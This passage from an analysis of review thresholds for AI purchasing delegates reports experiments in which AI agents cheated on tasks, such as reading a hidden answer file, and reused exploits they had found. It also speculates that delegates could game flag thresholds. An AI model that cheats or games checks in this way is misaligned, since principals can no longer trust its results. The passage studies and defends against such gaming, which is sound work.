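Selection by surgeons is therefore a risk, but not inevitable. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. A principal can easily do the equivalent, because it knows every request it gave the delegate. It should count flags and costs per request, including the cost of requests that a person had to finish.

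### What AI agents have done

AI agents often exploit weaknesses in how people score them. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent had to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the file was acceptable, but trying to read it counted as cheating. Averaged over ten types of task, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

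Good conduct in one kind of work didn't guarantee it in another. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games but in every task that involved preparing documents for clients. Telling agents to do their own work often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after that reminder. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty didn't cheat less. Phan and colleagues point out that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted. Similarly, setting off few triggers shows only that a delegate mostly avoided the outcomes those triggers detect.

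An agent that remembers earlier attempts may keep using an exploit once it has found one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of text games that contained a hidden way to cheat. Some needed several games to discover it, but a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Two of the five models never cheated in this version of the test. Fixing one exploit may not be enough, because *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) observes that such fixes tend to be followed by gaming in areas that nobody was monitoring.

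None of these experiments involved negotiation, so it is still conjecture that an AI delegate would settle just inside a threshold, hide a loss in the delivery charge or give up on hard suppliers to avoid review. To do so, it would first have to learn what triggers a review. The cheating agents could open a file that contained the answer, but a delegate might have to infer the threshold from a handful of past reviews. This would be much easier if its instructions stated the threshold or its training penalized flags. For now, delegates are more likely to adapt as in the example of versions A and B, where people choose whichever delegate gets the fewest flags.

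### Suppliers who learn the threshold

A counterparty has a simpler reason to look for the threshold, since it keeps any extra money the principal pays. With an expected price of $546 and a threshold of 1.25, the principal won't review a laptop purchase below about $580. A supplier that knows this can charge $34 more than expected on every laptop. The supplier might infer the threshold from which sales lead to questions afterwards, or the delegate might reveal it.

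The overcharge can grow if the principal calculates the expected price from the same supplier's recent sales. After a quarter of sales at $580, that becomes the expected price, and the supplier can charge up to $616 without being flagged. If it raises its price by the full 6.25% each quarter, the laptop will cost almost $700 after a year, still without a flag. Comparing the supplier's prices with its competitors' would reveal the increase.

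A cumulative chart would catch the supplier much sooner. On the chart designed to detect a shift of 0.3, each purchase that scores 1.24 adds 0.3 × (1.24 − 0.15), or about 0.33, to the running total. With a limit of 4, 13 such laptop purchases in a row would produce a signal, as long as the baseline stays fixed. The supplier would have to spread its overcharges thinly to avoid this. We don't know whether suppliers try to learn review thresholds, although the fish vendors in the earlier field experiment adapted to inspectors' schedules.

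### What the countermeasures cost

Random review makes every deal risky for anyone exploiting the threshold. If the principal samples 300 of the 8,693 deals that a threshold of 1.25 leaves unflagged, each has a 3.5% chance of review. A $34 overcharge would then be unprofitable only if a supplier that is caught loses about $1,000, for example in canceled orders.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold is a cheaper deterrent, because reviews of deals that score between 1 and 1.25 almost pay for themselves. If the principal reviewed a random 10% of these deals, the loss needed to deter the overcharge would fall to about $340. The supplier could respond by keeping its scores just below 1, but it would then gain only $27 per laptop.

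The principal could also draw a new threshold at random for each deal. The table shows how this affects the overcharge that is safe from a flag and the $33,800 that the principal gains from reviews at a fixed threshold.

| Threshold | Largest overcharge that is never flagged | Reduction in the principal's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1.25 | $34 | None |
| Random, from 1 to 1.5 | $27 | About $500 |
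| Random, from 0.5 to 2 | $14 | About $4,700 |

The narrow range has little downside and makes a score of 1.24 risky, because that score would be flagged almost half the time. The wide range protects better, but it wastes many reviews on ordinary deals and leaves some bad ones unreviewed. It is probably worthwhile only if the principal has evidence that someone is exploiting the threshold.

Keeping the threshold secret has no downside at first, but the threshold tends to leak. The vendor sees which deals lead to questions, and training a delegate on the number of flags it gets teaches it roughly what the threshold is. The principal should at least leave the threshold out of the delegate's instructions.

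Secrecy may also be unfair, because a vendor or an employee could lose money or a job under a rule they weren't allowed to see. This objection is strong if a flag itself leads to a penalty, but much weaker if it leads only to a review and the standard of conduct is public. Drivers, for example, know the speed limit but not where the police will check it. Penalties should therefore depend on the failures a review finds, which also removes much of the reason to settle just inside the threshold or avoid difficult suppliers.

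Secret selection can still be unfair to people who did nothing wrong. A vendor whose deals are reviewed three times as often as a competitor's has to spend time answering questions, and it can't tell whether the reason is its prices or that somebody dislikes it. The principal could let an independent person inspect the selection rules and publish thresholds once they are no longer in use. It could also tell each vendor how often its deals were reviewed and how many failures the reviews found. This would help vendors guess the current threshold, so the principal would have to rely more on random review.
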